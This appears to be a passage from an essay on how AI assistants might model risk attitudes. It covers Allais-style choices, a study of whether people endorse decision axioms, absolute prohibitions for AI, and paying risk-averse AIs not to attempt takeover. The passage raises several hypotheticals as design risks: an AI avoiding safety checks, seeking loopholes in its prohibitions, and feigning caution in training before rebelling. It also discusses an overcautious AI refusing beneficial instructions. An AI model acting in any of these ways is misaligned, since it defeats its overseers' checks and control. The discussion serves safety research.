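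Another difficulty is that a user's answers to a common questionnaire can fit both an agent that obeys independence and one that violates it. In ten questions, people choose between a safer gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both gambles and rises from 10% in the first question to 100% in the last. Someone who is risk neutral picks the safer gamble four times and then switches, but most people switch later. Suppose a user switches after six. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the prize would do the same, and so would a risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² and utility linear in money. Yet if the Allais choices offered $2 million instead of $5 million, the expected utility maximiser would take the mixed gamble over the sure million, while the risk-weighted agent would take the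 sure million. Both would choose the 10% chance of $2 million in the other pair, so only the risk-weighted agent would violate independence.

An agent that fitted a square-root curve to this user's ten answers might therefore choose wrongly when one option offered a guaranteed outcome. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue against treating any formal theory of risk as a true description of users. For an assistant, this means testing its model of the user's attitude to risk on the kinds of choices it will make.

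### Whether people stand by their choices

Suppose the assistant correctly learns that its user makes the Allais choices. Whether it should copy them depends on whether the user would call them a mistake. If the user would, an agent that obeys independence might serve the user better than one that copies those choices. But if the user has thought about the axiom and rejects it, an agent that obeys it anyway overrides a considered preference.

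Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tested this on people. They presented four axioms as "choice assistants" and asked subjects whether they wanted each one to choose for them. Subjects then made 20 choices between lotteries, after which they saw their choices next to their opinions of the axioms and could change either. The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the subject changed the choices to fit the axiom and ended up endorsing it. They counted it as intentional if the subject kept violating the axiom and ended up rejecting it.

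Nearly 70% of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions were intentional. The researchers could classify about half of their subjects. Of those, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% intentionally violated at least one. Since the last group is about a quarter of all subjects, the study doesn't show that most people reject the axioms.

The axiom closest to independence in the experiment was branch independence. Under this axiom, if two lotteries share a payoff with the same probability, changing that payoff in both must not change the preference between them. The Allais choices violate it when the shared $1 million becomes nothing. More of the violations were intentional than mistaken, as with every other axiom tested except stochastic dominance.

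In an earlier experiment, by contrast, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found that many people endorsed the axioms and later changed their choices to fit them. Herweg and colleagues think the design encouraged this, because it presented the axioms beside implausible rules and let people revise only if they had endorsed an axiom and then broken it. Their own design tends to discourage it, because they chose lotteries known to make people think about regret and displayed the payoffs so that subjects could see what each option would have paid on the same draw. Since previous research found that regret has much less effect when the options appear as text, they repeated the choices with a text display for a separate group.

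An assistant also decides how to present options, so it could influence the attitude it is trying to learn. It would be safer to show the user both Allais choices together, explain what they have in common, and ask about them in more than one format. If the user still wants the guarantee in one case and the long shot in the other, a proxy has a good reason to comply. It can still protect the user from the dealer by keeping to a policy the user approved in advance.

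### Prohibitions that no benefit outweighs

Designers may also want an agent to depart from expected utility for reasons unrelated to its user's preferences. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems never to do certain things, however much good they expect to result. If an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is far more likely that its goals are wrong than that we would want it to go ahead. A fixed prohibition would stop it even if nobody had noticed the error in its goals.

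A strict ban on any risk of killing would rule out driving to the shops. Barrington therefore has the agent calculate how badly it expects to violate its duties and round the result, so that small enough risks count as zero. The agent compares options by this rounded figure and breaks ties by expected value. The rounding makes the agent violate independence. Without it, the agent would violate only continuity, like the agent that always puts preventing a leak of customer records first.

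In his example, Ronnie points a revolver at Amber. One of its 100 chambers is loaded. If that chamber is in place, pulling the trigger kills Amber, and not pulling it lets many other people die. If an empty chamber is in place, pulling only frightens her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save. He would not pull if he knew the chamber was loaded, and he would have no reason to if he knew it was empty. But when he doesn't know, he rounds the 1% risk of killing her down to zero and pulls the trigger for the chance to save many people.

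Barrington answers the charge of irrationality by saying that sure-loss arguments are about an agent's outcomes, whereas this agent also cares about its duties. That reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose a friend is about to tell Ronnie which chamber is in place. Ronnie foresees that he will refuse to pull whatever he hears, so he will pay the friend to keep quiet and then pull without knowing. A better plan would be to listen and pull only if the chamber is loaded. It carries the same 1% risk of killing Amber, saves the same people, never frightens her for nothing and costs no money. Before the friend speaks, that plan is better even by Ronnie's own standard, but he can't trust himself to carry it out. If he became resolute and the chamber was loaded, he would shoot Amber knowing that it would kill her, which the prohibition was meant to prevent.

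The reason for the payment matters more to a designer than the payment itself. An AI system with this structure may avoid a safety check because the result could rule out an action it would otherwise take. Its designers would need a separate rule that requires the check.

Small risks can also add up. If an agent treats a 1% risk of killing someone as zero and takes it in a hundred separate sessions, there is a 63% chance that it kills at least one person. Barrington suggests that the agent round fewer risks down to zero once it has taken some. The agent would then have to remember the risks it had taken, and a hundred copies would need a shared record of the risks they had all taken.

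Barrington also considers whether capable agents would learn to discard their prohibitions because expected value maximisers do better. He answers that this depends on what training rewards. Designers could penalise a medical system for prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient recovers. Alternatively, they could train one module to propose actions and another to veto those with unacceptable risks. In neither case would the agent gain reward by ignoring the prohibition. This is a good answer to the claim that training must remove the prohibition, but it is less reassuring about a system that meets new situations after training. Barrington accepts that such a system would have a motive to look for loopholes.

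### Caution about an AI's own resources

Another safety proposal keeps all four axioms. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which Thornley co-wrote, recommends making AI systems cautious about the money and computing power they control themselves. An AI with the wrong goals might then prefer a reliable wage to a risky attempt to take over the world. The recommended utility function is exponential:

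u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. However rich the AI becomes, its utility stays below 1. Suppose that it has a 50% chance of a successful takeover and would otherwise end up with nothing. If it cooperates, it believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promised. An offer of x dollars is enough if 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) exceeds 0.50, which it does at $394. With a yearly discount rate of 10%, that is a wage of about ten cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same beliefs would want about 98% of the universe.

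Making the AI too risk-averse would make it dangerous again, in a different way. Suppose it could instead steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The AI described here would prefer the 51% chance of $394, but an AI more than about seven times as risk-averse would steal the $10.

The AI would not have to apply the same caution to its user's affairs. Forethought compares the AI to a hedge fund trader who is careful with personal savings but whose bonus rewards taking reasonable risks with the fund's money. An employer could pay the AI in a way that leads it to handle a client's investments with whatever attitude to risk the client wants. The AI's own caution is more likely to affect its work if it cares about people's welfare and would spend its resources on that. It would then be cautious about welfare too, and might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but would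 slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe.

Thornley is best known in this debate for doubting that advanced agents must satisfy the axioms, but under this proposal the agent satisfies them by design. An exponential agent has no inconsistency for a dealer to exploit or for the agent itself to repair. By Samuelson's theorem, repeating a gamble doesn't weaken its caution either. Copies of a risk-weighted model that cared about their combined wealth might each turn down a gamble and then agree to take it together, as the designer with a hundred rescues does. For this purpose, then, a designer has a reason to choose caution that obeys independence over caution that violates it. The designer also has a reason to choose it over making an AI accept shutdown by giving it incomplete preferences, since Wentworth and Lorell argue that the AI might later complete them.

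Consistency doesn't guarantee that an AI's caution is real or that it will last. An AI that already wanted to take over could act cautiously during training and wait. Forethought hopes to instil the caution before a model understands its situation well enough to do this. Even a genuinely cautious AI would rebel once it thought it was more likely to succeed than to be paid. A reader of the Forethought newsletter objected that the proposal would therefore prevent the failed early rebellions that might have warned people. The reply was that people could pay a misaligned AI to reveal its goals, which would give a similar warning without the damage.

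In the Gemma models that Dhoot and colleagues trained, caution about money carried over strongly to hours of computing time, but only weakly to lives saved and to a user's money. This pattern may suit a proposal that concerns the AI's own resources. The harder test is whether caution carries over to much larger stakes. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, and reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical sums. Those sums were hypothetical, and nobody can safely test whether a model would decline a real chance to take over the world.
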